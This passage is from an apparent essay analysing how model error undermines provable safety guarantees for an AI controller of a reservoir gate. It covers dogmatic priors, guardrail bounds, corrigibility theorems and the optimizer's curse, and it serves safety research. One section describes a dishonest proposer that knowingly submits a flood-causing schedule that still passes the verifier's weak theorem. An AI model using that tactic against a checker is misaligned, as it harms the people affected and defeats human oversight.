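The argument depends on whether topology is the right way to measure size here. Belot acknowledges that it can clash with other measures, since some subsets of the line from 0 to 1 are topologically negligible but have a total length of 1. A Bayesian may prefer to measure size by probability, but the only probability available is the agent's own, and the dispute is about whether to trust it. Belot later extended the argument in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* to Dawid's forecasters, who are also certain they will succeed even though success is topologically rare.

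Belot's argument assumes countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. *Bayesian Humility* (Elga, 2016) points out that Bayesians who drop this rule can doubt that they will reach the truth. But *Deceptive Credences* (2020) argues that the modest probabilities proposed along these lines can converge to certainty in a falsehood, which seems worse than pride. *Pride and Probability* instead defends Bayesians by showing that convergence to the truth is topologically typical for several natural classes of problems, though not for every problem in a sufficiently complex class.

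Belot's result matters less for a reservoir than Dawid's. Estimating a fixed chance of failure is like estimating the bias of a coin, and Belot agrees that this is easy for any agent whose prior does not exclude some range of values. His charge is more relevant to very broad priors such as Solomonoff's. Even there, computer programs can generate only countably many of the possible sequences, so nearly all of the troublesome ones are sequences that no program generates. Someone who thinks the world is computable can ignore those.

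### A prior that makes a bad policy optimal

Dawid's and Belot's agents only observe, but an agent that acts also affects what it observes, so it may never see the evidence that would correct its prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this for AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent. AIXI's prior gives a positive probability to every computable environment, and AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected future reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

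That prior excludes no computable world, so it seems as fair as a prior can be. But take any computable policy, however foolish, and any small positive number ε. Leike and Hutter show that there is a prior of this kind for which the policy's next action is the only optimal one, as long as the policy's expected future reward stays above ε. They call it the dogmatic prior and construct it as follows:

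1. Start with an ordinary prior over all computable environments, and let ξ be the mixture of their predictions.
2. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows the policy. After the agent's first departure from it, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell.
3. Mix the two, giving ν a share of 1/(1 + ε) and ξ a share of ε/(1 + ε).
4. While the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so nothing the agent sees can change their shares.
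5. Departing from the policy earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, which makes at most ε/(1 + ε) on average. This is less than ε, and following the policy earns more than ε. The agent therefore follows the policy.

For example, suppose the agent earns 1 for each digit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third digit right. An AIXI with the corresponding dogmatic prior earns 1/3 on average, although it could do better by guessing at random. Leike and Hutter point out that such priors can mislead Bayesian reinforcement learners in general, with some exceptions. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adapts the proof to further classes of environments.

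The reservoir controller can have a dogmatic prior as well. Suppose holding is no longer worth 0 for certain, because the prior gives a probability of 0.02 to an old rumor that the dam collapses if the gate stays shut on a rainy night, with a utility of -1,000. Holding is then worth -20. Even a controller that knows the levee is weak can now prove that releasing is better, since -9.01 ≥ -20. It releases on every rainy night and floods the town about once in a hundred times. It never learns that the rumor is false, because it never keeps the gate shut on a rainy night.

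This controller predicts very accurately what happens when it releases. AIXI similarly learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, but generally not those of actions it never takes. A good forecasting record is therefore weak evidence for the target theorem, which compares an action with the fallback. Whenever the proof succeeds, the agent does not take the fallback, so it does not learn what the fallback would have done.

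The usual remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by the probability it currently assigns to each, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Leike and Hutter warn that the exploration needed for one kind of guarantee includes actions the agent considers likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. They also suggest treating the dogmatic prior as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural prior.

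### When evidence corrects the prior

A Bayesian can correctly reply that an agent has only its own probabilities to act on, which is a good defense of the agent. Kadane argues similarly in his comment on Dawid that coherence only requires beliefs to be consistent with one another and does not oblige anyone else to share them. For the same reason, the people deciding whether to run the controller do not have to adopt its prior.

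A stronger reply is that evidence eventually overwhelms a poor prior. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that this happens under a fairly weak condition, which is that the agent gives a positive probability to every event that has a positive probability under the true distribution. Then, with probability one under the true distribution, the agent's forecasts of the whole future approach the true ones in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. The condition holds if the prior is a list of hypotheses and the true one has a positive probability. This is much better than Dawid's theorem, which gives certainty only under the forecaster's own probabilities.

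But merging takes time and concerns only what the agent observes, so it does not help the controller that never holds. Suppose the levee is weak and the controller uses the original two-levee prior. Every safe release makes it slightly more confident that the levee is sound. After 100 safe releases, its probability for the weak levee has dropped from 1% to about 0.37%. Since a sound levee never breaks, the controller learns that the levee is weak when it first breaks and floods the town, which happens on average at the hundredth release.

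If the true hypothesis is missing from the prior, the evidence may never correct the mistake. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that a Bayesian's probabilities then generally concentrate on the hypotheses closest to the truth. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes the same behavior for independent observations. Closeness there is measured by relative entropy, which is roughly how quickly evidence accumulates against a hypothesis.

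The closest hypothesis can still be disastrous to act on. Suppose the levee actually breaks once in 500 releases, so that releasing is worth -1.002, and the prior contains only the break probabilities 0.0001 and 0.01, weighted equally. Each break favors 0.01 by a factor of 100, while each safe release favors 0.0001 by about 1%. In 10,000 releases, the controller should see about 20 breaks and 9,980 safe releases. Together the safe releases outweigh the breaks, leaving odds of about 1,300 to 1 in favor of 0.0001. The controller then proves that releasing is worth about 0.89, so it keeps releasing and flooding the town.

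The favored model predicts one break in 10,000 releases and there have been 20, so the problem is obvious without advanced statistics. Dawid shows that if a forecaster's prior covers a family of models containing the true one, the forecaster will, under mild conditions, in fact be well calibrated. Bad calibration therefore discredits the whole family, including the model that updating has made nearly certain.

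The builders could repair this prior by including every chance between 0 and 1, but they would still assume that the chance stays the same from one release to the next, which is false if each release washes away some soil. A richer model could include erosion but might leave out something else. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that the problem is general, because an agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world and cannot hold an accurate, detailed model of it. The true universe is therefore not among the agent's hypotheses, which the paper notes ruins a number of theoretical guarantees.

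### From an average to a bound for the actual world

If the prior includes the truth, a guarantee can be stronger than an average. Bengio and Cohen's team explain the idea with a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. A vote could go against the member who is right. But if even the most pessimistic member thinks an action's risk is below some limit, the true risk must be below it too.

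Using the highest chance of harm under any conceivable theory would rule out every action, so the method keeps only the plausible theories. It ranks theories from most to least probable, using their current probabilities, and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let δ be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, and *w\** the prior probability of the true theory. If α is less than δ*w\**, then with probability at least 1 - δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest chance under any theory kept.

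The proof works because data from the true theory rarely make that theory look very improbable. One divided by the true theory's current probability does not increase on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 - δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ*w\**, and the theory stays on the committee.

For the reservoir, let δ be 5% and count a broken levee as harm. The builders do not know which theory is true, so they use the smaller of the two prior probabilities, 0.01, and set α just below 0.0005. The weak-levee theory has a probability of 0.01, well above α, so it stays in the committee, and the bound on the chance of a break is 1%. This guarantees only that releasing is worth at least -9.01, so a controller that relies on the bound keeps the gate closed. About 300 safe releases would remove the weak-levee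 theory from the committee. A levee that really is weak has a 4.9% chance of surviving that many, just under the permitted 5%. The cautious controller cannot collect this evidence itself because it will not open the gate, but records of earlier releases by human operators could provide it.

A longer list of theories requires a smaller α. With a million equally probable theories, α would have to be below 0.00000005, and any far-fetched theory with a probability above that level could block a release. Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if the reward is too high. With a very small α, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging over the theories. For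 actions with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually led it to underestimate the danger. The true theory was always on the list in the simulation, which favored the method.

If the truth is missing, the bound can fail. In the example with chances of 0.0001 and 0.01, enough evidence would remove 0.01 from the committee. The bound would then be 0.0001, a twentieth of the true chance. Bounds that hold for every model in a set, without assigning the models probabilities, don't require choosing *w\**, but they too apply to the actual world only if the set contains it.

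A more recent paper from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded, lists similar conditions for a much more ambitious system. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose an AI that estimates the probabilities of statements in ordinary language. Training pushes its estimates toward the Bayesian posterior, the prior updated on all the data. A guardrail uses these estimates to block answers that would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. Their theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. But they define "dangerous" by the harm that the posterior predicts, and they state that safety is relative to the posterior, not the true distribution.

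To connect the posterior with the world, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues require at least one of the causal models under consideration to be correct and every model to have a positive prior probability. The data must eventually reveal everything about the correct model that observation can reveal, and the mechanisms behind future events must already have operated in the past. Separately, the guardrail must keep the total added harm acceptably low even when the predictions match the posterior perfectly. The theorem does not establish this, so someone has to check it or assume it for each deployment.

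They defend the first requirement by noting that their models can use natural language, mathematics and code of any length, which is enough to express every known scientific model. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the list of hypotheses is too narrow, but a weaker one to Demski and Garrabrant, because a true model that could be written down in principle may still be far too large for any real computer to use.

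Even if the truth is on the list, finite data may leave it with a low probability. If the posterior still gives the weak levee 1%, a perfectly honest predictor puts the risk of a flood at 0.0001. A guardrail that tolerates this risk will let the controller open the gate, and if the levee is in fact weak, the town faces a risk a hundred times as large. The LawZero team writes that its theorems do not settle whether the data are good enough for the posterior to reflect such hazards.

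## Calculating how much a model error can cost

If the levee really breaks in one release out of 500, a release with a proved value of 0.8999 has a true value of -1.002. For any action, we can calculate the furthest the true value can fall below the proved value from the size of the error in the model's probabilities and the gap between the best and worst utilities. The true probabilities are again objective chances.

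### Measuring the error

Total variation distance, which Blackwell and Dubins used to compare forecasts with the truth, also works for the model's error. To calculate it, take the difference between the two probabilities of each outcome, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the total:

$$TV(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

For a release, there are only two outcomes to compare:

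| Outcome | Model | Truth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levee holds | 0.9999 | 0.998 | 0.0019 |
| Levee breaks | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.0019 |

The differences add up to 0.0038, so the distance is half that, 0.0019. We halve the sum because it counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no outcome in common.

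An error of 0.0019 is hard to notice. Tulsiani (2025) explains in *Information and Coding Theory* that total variation measures how well any test can tell two distributions apart from one sample. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the model or the true distribution generates the result of one release, and an engineer must guess which from the result. The best guessing rule is right 50.095% of the time. Engineers would need to watch a great many releases to do much better.

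### The transfer bound

Suppose the true distribution is within a distance *e* of the model's. To turn one into the other, we have to move a total probability of at most *e* from some outcomes to others. At worst, we take all of it from the best outcome and put it on the worst. If *R* is the range of the utilities, meaning the best minus the worst, this costs *eR*. Therefore

$$EU_{\text{true}}(a) \geq EU_M(a) - eR.$$

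*A Framework for Improving the Reliability of Black-box Variational Inference* (2022) defines total variation as the largest difference between two distributions in the expected value of any function whose values span at most 1. With that definition, the bound is the total variation multiplied by *R*.

For the reservoir, *R* is 1 - (-1,000) = 1,001 and *e* is 0.0019, so the loss is at most 1.9019. Subtracting this from 0.8999 leaves -1.002, which is exactly what the release is worth. The loss reaches its maximum here because the model assigns all the misplaced probability to the best outcome, when it really belongs to the worst. No tighter bound is possible from *e* and *R* alone.

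The same arithmetic gives the largest error the controller can tolerate. If the levee breaks with probability *p*, opening the gate is worth 1 - 1,001*p*, which is negative once *p* exceeds 1/1,001. The model's figure of 0.0001 can therefore be too low by about 0.0009 before opening the gate becomes a mistake. In general, if the proved value exceeds the required bound by a margin *m*, the real value also meets the bound as long as *e* is no more than *m/R*. On the scale from 0 to 1 that Fallenstein and Soares use, *R* is 1, so the tolerable error equals the margin, which is about 0.0009 here.

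### Comparing two actions

The target theorem compares an action with the fallback, and the model can be wrong about both. The action may be worse than the model implies by *eR* and the fallback better by *eR*, so an advantage proved in the model can shrink by 2*eR*. In the reservoir example, the advantage can shrink by only *eR* because the fallback, holding, is certain to be worth 0. If the value of holding were uncertain too, the tolerable error would be only about 0.00045.

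The loss can reach the full 2*eR only if the two errors point in opposite directions. An error that affects both actions in the same way largely cancels out. Suppose the builders overlooked a 0.001 chance of an earthquake that floods the town under either action. Holding is then worth -1 and releasing about -0.101. Both values are much lower than the model's, but releasing is still better by 0.899.

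The suggester-verifier design does not require a margin. If the model put the chance of a break at exactly 1/1,001, the theorem would read 0 ≥ 0. The checker would accept it, and the gate would open although the slightest underestimate of the risk makes releasing the worse choice. A theorem proved with no margin has no protection against model error. The builders could demand a stronger one:

$$EU(o, a) \geq EU(o, \text{fallback}) + 2eR$$

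A checker can handle this just as easily. But the builders have to supply *e*, and they can't derive it from a proof inside the model. Their value also has to cover whichever action the proposer picks, because a search through many actions tends to find ones whose expected utility the model overestimates.

### Errors measured as relative entropy

People often measure a model's error as relative entropy instead, partly because many methods of training predictive models minimise it. Pinsker's inequality converts it to total variation. If *D* is the relative entropy between the truth and the model, in natural logarithms, then

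$$TV \leq \sqrt{D/2}.$$

For the levee, *D* is about 0.0041, so the inequality limits the error to 0.045. This bound is correct but about 24 times the real error of 0.0019, and it allows a loss of 45 when the margin is only 0.9.

Pinsker's inequality is weakest when the probabilities are small. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a refined version for this case, which lowers the limit for the levee to about 0.008. According to the textbook, solving for the unknown probability numerically gives an even tighter limit. With only two outcomes, this recovers the true figure of 0.002 exactly if we know that the model's estimate is too low.

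When *D* is 2 or more, Pinsker's inequality gives a limit of at least 1, which every pair of distributions satisfies anyway. *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) recommends a less familiar inequality by Bretagnolle and Huber, $TV \leq \sqrt{1 - e^{-D}}$ (where *e* is the base of natural logarithms), whose limit is always below 1. But a limit slightly below 1 helps little when *R* is 1,001.

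### Rare outcomes and unlimited losses

A model can be very accurate overall and still lead to the wrong decision. The controller's model assigns every event a probability within 0.2 percentage points of the true one. Even a model in which the levee never breaks would predict 998 out of 1,000 releases correctly, and a controller using it would open the gate every time.

A much larger error can do less harm. Suppose a successful release sometimes leaves the river muddy, which lowers its utility from 1 to 0.9. If the model's probability of mud is off by 0.3, its expected utility for the release is off by only 0.03. In total variation, this error is more than 150 times the levee error, but its effect on expected utility is about a sixtieth as large.

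The transfer bound does not account for this difference, because it multiplies the whole error by the whole range, and so it allows a loss of 300 for the mud. Builders can get a much tighter bound by treating the outcomes separately. If they know that the model is wrong by at most 0.3 about mud and by at most 0.0005 about breaks, the loss cannot exceed 0.03 + 0.5005, or about 0.53. They most need a limit on the error in the probability of a disaster, which a good average score on ordinary days does not provide.

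If utilities have no lower limit, *R* is infinite and the transfer bound guarantees nothing. Some outcome is bad enough to eliminate the margin, however small *e* is. An overlooked one-in-a-billion chance of an outcome with a utility of -10 billion lowers expected utility by 10.

Builders can avoid this by setting a floor on utility, but where to set it is a judgement about values. If the floor is -1,000 and flooding one town already scores -1,000, flooding two counts the same. A floor is unnecessary if large losses are exponentially rare in the model and the relative entropy between truth and model is limited, because the true expected loss is then limited too. A proof can establish how rare the losses are in the model, but the limit on relative entropy has to come from elsewhere. There is no such limit if the model gives probability zero to something that can happen.

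### Errors that build up over time

A controller that runs for years makes a long series of decisions, and each one affects the situation it faces next. The usual mathematical description is a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state, the controller acts and receives a reward, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Let the rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let a reward *t* steps in the future count for *g<sup>t</sup>* times its size, where the discount factor *g* is less than 1. The total discounted reward then cannot exceed 1/(1 - *g*), which is 100 when *g* is 0.99.

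Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, needed to know when a learning agent could rely on its own model. They proved that if the model is close enough to reality, every policy earns nearly the same in both, and they called this result the Simulation Lemma. In its modern form, the lemma assumes that the model's next-state probabilities are within total variation distance *e* of the true ones for every state and action. If the rewards are correct, a policy's real value differs from its value in the model by at most

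$$\frac{g\,e}{(1-g)^2}.$$

The proof applies the transfer bound at each step:

1. Let *D* now stand for the largest gap between a policy's value in the model and in reality, over all starting states.
2. The first reward is the same in both.
3. The model misplaces a probability of at most *e* among the next states, whose values lie between 0 and 1/(1 - *g*). This costs at most *e*/(1 - *g*), multiplied by *g* because it happens one step later.
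4. From the next state onward, the gap is again at most *D*, also multiplied by *g*.
5. So *D* ≤ *ge*/(1 - *g*) + *gD*, and solving for *D* gives the lemma.

With *g* = 0.99 and *e* = 0.001, the loss can be as much as 9.9 out of a possible 100. An error of a tenth of a percentage point per step can therefore reduce the policy's utility by about a tenth of the maximum.

The factor 1/(1 - *g*) appears twice because the model has many chances to be wrong, and each mistake can have consequences for a long time. Suppose the controller releases water every day, earning 1 on a good day and 0 on the day of a flood. If engineers repair the levee overnight, a model that underestimates the chance of a break by 0.0019 overestimates the total by only 0.19. If the first break instead destroys the town for good and every later day earns 0, the same error makes the model predict a total of 99.0 when the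 real total is 83.3, an overestimate more than 80 times as large. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observes that errors in the rewards do less damage than errors in the transitions, because the factor applies to reward errors only once.

In Kearns and Singh's original lemma, the allowed error in each transition probability is inversely proportional to the square of the largest possible payoff. If the payoffs span 1,001 instead of 1 and the acceptable loss stays the same, the allowed error becomes about a million times smaller. Their proof sets rare transitions aside because a path seldom includes one and the limited payoffs cap the loss when it does. With a flood at -1,000, a transition must be very rare before it can be ignored.

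### When the simulation lemma is loose

The modern bound can exceed the total available reward. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this to the standard proof, which in effect lets the model misplace a fresh *e* of probability at every step. Over a long enough period this adds up to more than all the probability there is. They instead keep track of how much the real and modelled distributions of states still overlap. At least a fraction 1 - *e* of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 - *e*)<sup>*t*</sup> remains after *t* steps. With correct rewards, this leads to a smaller bound:

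$$\frac{1}{1-g} - \frac{1}{1-g(1-e)}$$

For *g* = 0.99, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Error per step | Standard bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.02 | 198 | 66 |

Lobel and Parr's bound can't be made smaller without further assumptions, because they describe a case that reaches it exactly. In the model, a system earns 1 at every step forever, but in reality it has a probability *e* at each step of entering a state where it earns nothing and which it can never leave. The town that never recovers from its first flood is close to this worst case.

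Both bounds use the largest error in any state, even one that the policy never reaches. A reservoir model might predict droughts badly, but that would not matter for a policy that runs only in the rainy season. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version that uses the average error over the states and actions the policy encounters in the model. The 2022 survey describes another version, which uses the average error over the training data and adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that produced the data. If human operators rarely opened the gate in heavy rain, the model's average error on their records may be small, but that is little evidence of its accuracy for a policy that opens the gate every time it rains heavily.

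*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that further improvement has to come from how people train their models, because no tighter analysis of the gap is available.

The bound also doubles here when two policies are compared. Lobel and Parr show that the model's best policy may fall short of the best policy in reality by twice the bound for a single policy. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) uses the same argument for a simulator that is wrong about immediate results and therefore about which states follow. With *g* = 0.99 and *e* = 0.001, a new policy would have to beat the fallback policy by about 18 points out of 100 in the model before we could be sure it was really better.

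### Theorems that include the error

Some recent safety theorems include an error term, so a reader can see how much a given inaccuracy weakens the guarantee. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) studies assistants that are meant to accept correction and shutdown. In the simplest version, the assistant can act, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. Its utility function combines, from highest weight to lowest, deference to the human, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and usefulness.

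The weights create margins. Waiting for approval beats acting without it (or switching off) by at least Δ<sub>1</sub>, telling the truth beats lying by at least Δ<sub>2</sub>, and avoiding needless impact is better by at least Δ<sub>3</sub>. An assistant that acts without approval with probability *p* therefore gives up at least *p*Δ<sub>1</sub> in expected utility. If it is close to optimal, it cannot be giving up much, so *p* must be small. Adding up the three kinds of failure gives

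$$P(\text{failure}) \leq \left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1}+\frac{1}{\Delta_2}+\frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}).$$

Here ε<sub>ctrl</sub> is how far the assistant's policy falls short of the best one, and ε<sub>model</sub> is the largest error in its learned utility function. The chance of failure is at most 12% if every margin is at least 1, the policy is optimal, and the learned utility is never off by more than 0.01.

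In this theorem, "model error" means a mistake about what is valuable, so ε<sub>model</sub> measures the error in the learned utility function. Wrong beliefs about a levee would have to be counted in ε<sub>ctrl</sub>. Nayebi defines ε<sub>ctrl</sub> by the true utility, which makes it hard to measure but also means that it already includes any loss from learning the wrong utility function. The bound would therefore hold without the 4ε<sub>model</sub>. Builders can more easily measure how far a policy falls short by the *learned* utility. If ε<sub>ctrl</sub> is defined that way, the same reasoning requires an extra 2ε<sub>model</sub>, because the error can affect both sides of a comparison.

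Over several rounds, the conditions become much harder to meet. The model error is divided by 1 - *g*, and each margin has to outweigh everything that could change in later rounds. Nayebi shows in an appendix that suitable weights exist only if *g* is below one third, or lower still in some cases, unless the builders also clip the rewards. An agent with such a low *g* gives little weight to future rewards. Discounting also means that a late failure barely lowers expected utility, so we can infer little about late failures from knowing that the agent is nearly optimal. The theorem accounts for this with a multiplier that grows with the number of rounds. For *g* = 0.3 and ten rounds, the multiplier is about 73,000, so the bound is informative only if the errors are tiny.

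*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead considers errors in the model's transition probabilities. For goals that consist of *n* subgoals in order, it proves that an agent's chance of success in reality differs from its chance in the model by at most *n* times the largest total variation error in any one step. This is because each step adds at most one such error to the distance between the real and modelled histories. The bound grows in proportion to *n*, rather than *n*², because success counts only once. For 100 steps and an error of at most 0.001 per step, the two chances differ by at most 10 percentage points. The proof allows only one step per subgoal, so it does not cover goals without a time limit.

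Their main theorem works in the other direction, using an agent's behaviour to determine how accurate its internal model is. The agent chooses between two goals, such as seeing a certain transition exactly three times in *n* attempts or exactly four times. The number at which its preference switches gives an estimate of the probability it assigns to the transition. For an agent that always chooses as well as possible, this estimate is within 1/(2(*n* + 1)) of the true probability. The bound is wider for agents that sometimes choose badly.

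This is too coarse for the levee unless *n* is large. With 100 attempts, zero breaks is a more likely outcome than one break whenever the chance of a break is below about 1%. An agent that puts that chance at 0.0001 would therefore make the same choices as one that puts it at 0.002, and the method would estimate about 0.005 for both. The error would be within the 0.0009 that the controller can tolerate only if *n* were at least 556.

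Together, the two results give only a weak guarantee for a plan as long as the test. If a test with *n* attempts limits the error to about 1/(2*n*) per step, the real chance of success for a plan of *n* such steps can still be 50 percentage points below the modelled one. Reducing this gap to 5 points takes a test with about ten times as many attempts as the plan has steps.

Lu and colleagues describe their certificate as a "scoped audit". To issue it, the tester needs the true probability of the transition, or a reliable estimate from a simulator or recorded data. They measured the method's accuracy only on transitions with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, a range that excludes a levee break at either 0.0001 or 0.002.

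## Correcting for a search that favours the model's errors

A model can be accurate for almost every action and still be wrong about the one the agent takes. The proposer searches for actions with high scores, and an action can score highly because it is good or because the model overrates it. The action the proposer finds is therefore more likely to be overrated than one picked at random.

### The optimizer's curse

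The decision analysts Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe this effect for people who choose the option with the highest estimated value. They assume that each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its error averages zero. In their simplest example every option is really worth 0, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates is then 0.85 on average, although the option behind it is worth nothing. The gap grows with the number of options:

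| Options considered | Average overrating of the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

Smith and Winkler's own figures stop at ten options, and the last two rows extend the same calculation.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that unbiased estimates always lead to disappointment or, at best, to none on average:

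1. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, or nobody would have chosen it.
2. Its true value is at most the true value of the best option.
3. So the chosen option is overrated by at least as much as the best option is.
4. Which option is truly best doesn't depend on the estimates, so the error in its estimate averages zero. The chosen option's error must therefore average zero or more.

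The proof doesn't require the errors to be normal or independent. The effect is largest when the options are equally good, because then only the errors distinguish them. If three options are worth -1, 0 and 1, the best-looking one is overrated by 0.54 on average and is the best 73% of the time. With gaps of 3 instead of 1, the overrating falls to 0.07. The 2006 article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) attributes the mistake to an error in the article's simulation.

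Errors that the options share do less damage. Suppose two equally good options each get an estimate that is too high or too low by the same amount, with even odds. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and people then choose an overrated option. If both options always have the same error, the chosen one is overrated only half the time, and the average disappointment is zero. Overlooking an earthquake that would flood the town whether or not the gate opens is a shared error.

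For the reservoir, the "estimate" is the action's expected utility in the model, and the error is the difference between that and its real expected utility. Suppose the proposer can choose among 1,000 plans for the gate, each with a real expected utility of -0.5, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest estimate will be about 0.47 on average. A proof that the plan with that estimate beats holding will be valid, even though holding would really be better.

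### How a 99% accurate model fails every time

The model's errors can be concentrated in a few plans instead of spread across all of them like random noise. Suppose the 1,000 plans are schedules for opening and closing the gate, and the model is exactly right about 990 of them, which are each worth at most 0.5. The other ten open and close the gate in a rhythm that sends waves against the levee. The model leaves out waves, so it scores each of these ten at 1.0. But the waves break the levee one time in a hundred, so each schedule is actually worth 0.99 - 10 = -9.01.

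A schedule picked at random is one of the bad ten 1% of the time, but a proposer that maximises expected utility always picks one of them and supplies a valid proof that 1.0 ≥ 0.

Demanding a larger margin makes this worse. If the builders require a proved value of at least 0.6, none of the 990 correctly modelled schedules can pass, so any schedule that does pass is one that the model gets wrong. A margin protects against errors of a known maximum size, but without a known maximum it can exclude every option except those that the model gets wrong.

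This proposer is honest. It has no information about waves and no preference for a bad schedule over one that really is worth 1.0. A dishonest proposer, which knows about the waves and aims to cause a flood, is harder to stop. Suppose the model scored the ten bad schedules at 0.4. The honest proposer maximizes the score, so it would choose a sound schedule worth 0.5 instead. The dishonest one could still submit a bad schedule, because the target theorem only requires an action at least as good as holding.

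Both cases fall under Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimise for it. Demski and Garrabrant call the optimizer's curse the "regressional" form of the law. In the "extremal" form, a strong search reaches unusual options for which the measure no longer works, as with the rhythmic schedules. In the "adversarial" form, another agent manipulates the measure. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the extremal and adversarial forms may not show up in weak searches, so a controller that did well when choosing among ten schedules could fail when choosing among a million. They also argue that a large enough space of options will contain some that carry out adversarial strategies, even if nobody put them there, so an honest proposer searching through computer programs might find one.

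### Planners that meet their models' errors

Ha and Schmidhuber gave an early demonstration in *World Models* (2018). They trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which monsters throw fireballs at the player, then trained a player entirely inside the imitation. When the imitation had little randomness, the player learned to move in ways that kept the imaginary monsters from shooting. It survived for more than 2,000 time steps in the imitation but fewer than 200 in the real game, which was no better than moving at random. Adding randomness made the imitation harder to exploit. A player trained in this version lasted about 900 steps in the imitation and about 1,100 in the real game.

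Later world models have the same problem. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish that a world model is safe, partly because optimization can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. When a planner consults the model, the planner's search determines which parts of the model matter most. If developers use the model only to train a policy, the policy can retain the model's biases after they discard the model.

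*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) measured how much harm a small error can do. In its experiments, a language model writes the rules of a board game as a program, and a conventional planner uses the program to look ahead and choose moves. The usual test for such a program is whether it correctly predicts every move in a sample of randomly played games.

The main experiment used a chess-like game on a five-by-five board, in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's general. Aguilar Martín added a rule that if both generals survive 100 moves, the side with more pieces wins. This rule decides about 2.5% of random games but roughly half of the games between competent planners, which often manoeuvre until they reach the move limit.

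A program without the rule has a 36% chance of passing a test of 40 random games, because that is the chance that the rule never comes up in them. The program is also correct for more than 98% of the positions its planner visits. But a planner using it scored 0.404 per game against an opponent with the true rules, counting a draw as half a win. When both planners had the true rules, the score in the same setup was 0.495. Each score comes from 2,400 games, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.065 to 0.117.

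That comparison used a hand-written program, so that the missing rule was the only difference. Aguilar Martín then asked a language model to write 20 programs from rules that omitted the tiebreak. Nine passed the test, and all nine did worse in play, with an average score of 0.345. When the language model received the complete rules, all 20 programs passed and scored 0.471.

The expected damage is the damage the missing rule would cause multiplied by the chance that the test misses it. For a rule that comes up in a fraction *r* of random games, and a test of *N* games, that chance is (1 - *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Doubling the test to 80 games cuts this chance from 36% to 13%. However, showing the language model examples of the missing rule did not help. In one set of 12 attempts, it was given the correct results next to its own wrong ones and never inferred the rule.

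Smaller games with complete rules showed no such gap. Programs for those games either failed the test or were right, or very nearly right, in the positions the planner reached. Aguilar Martín took a tic-tac-toe program that had passed the test, checked it against all 5,478 reachable positions, and found no error that could affect play.

I would not count the chess-like game as a pure case of the optimizer's curse. The planner failed to account for the value of spare pieces at the end, rather than seeking out positions that its program overrated. But the experiment does show that a planner can depend heavily on situations that random tests rarely reach, which is enough to make a high accuracy score misleading. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) provides similar evidence. One of its models predicted by looking up the most similar of 10,000 recorded transitions. It was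 perfect on cases like its data and always wrong on cases far outside them. A controller using this model earned 5.7, compared with 7.5 for one using exact code. That comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came from actions that the model overrated.

### Limiting the error for every action

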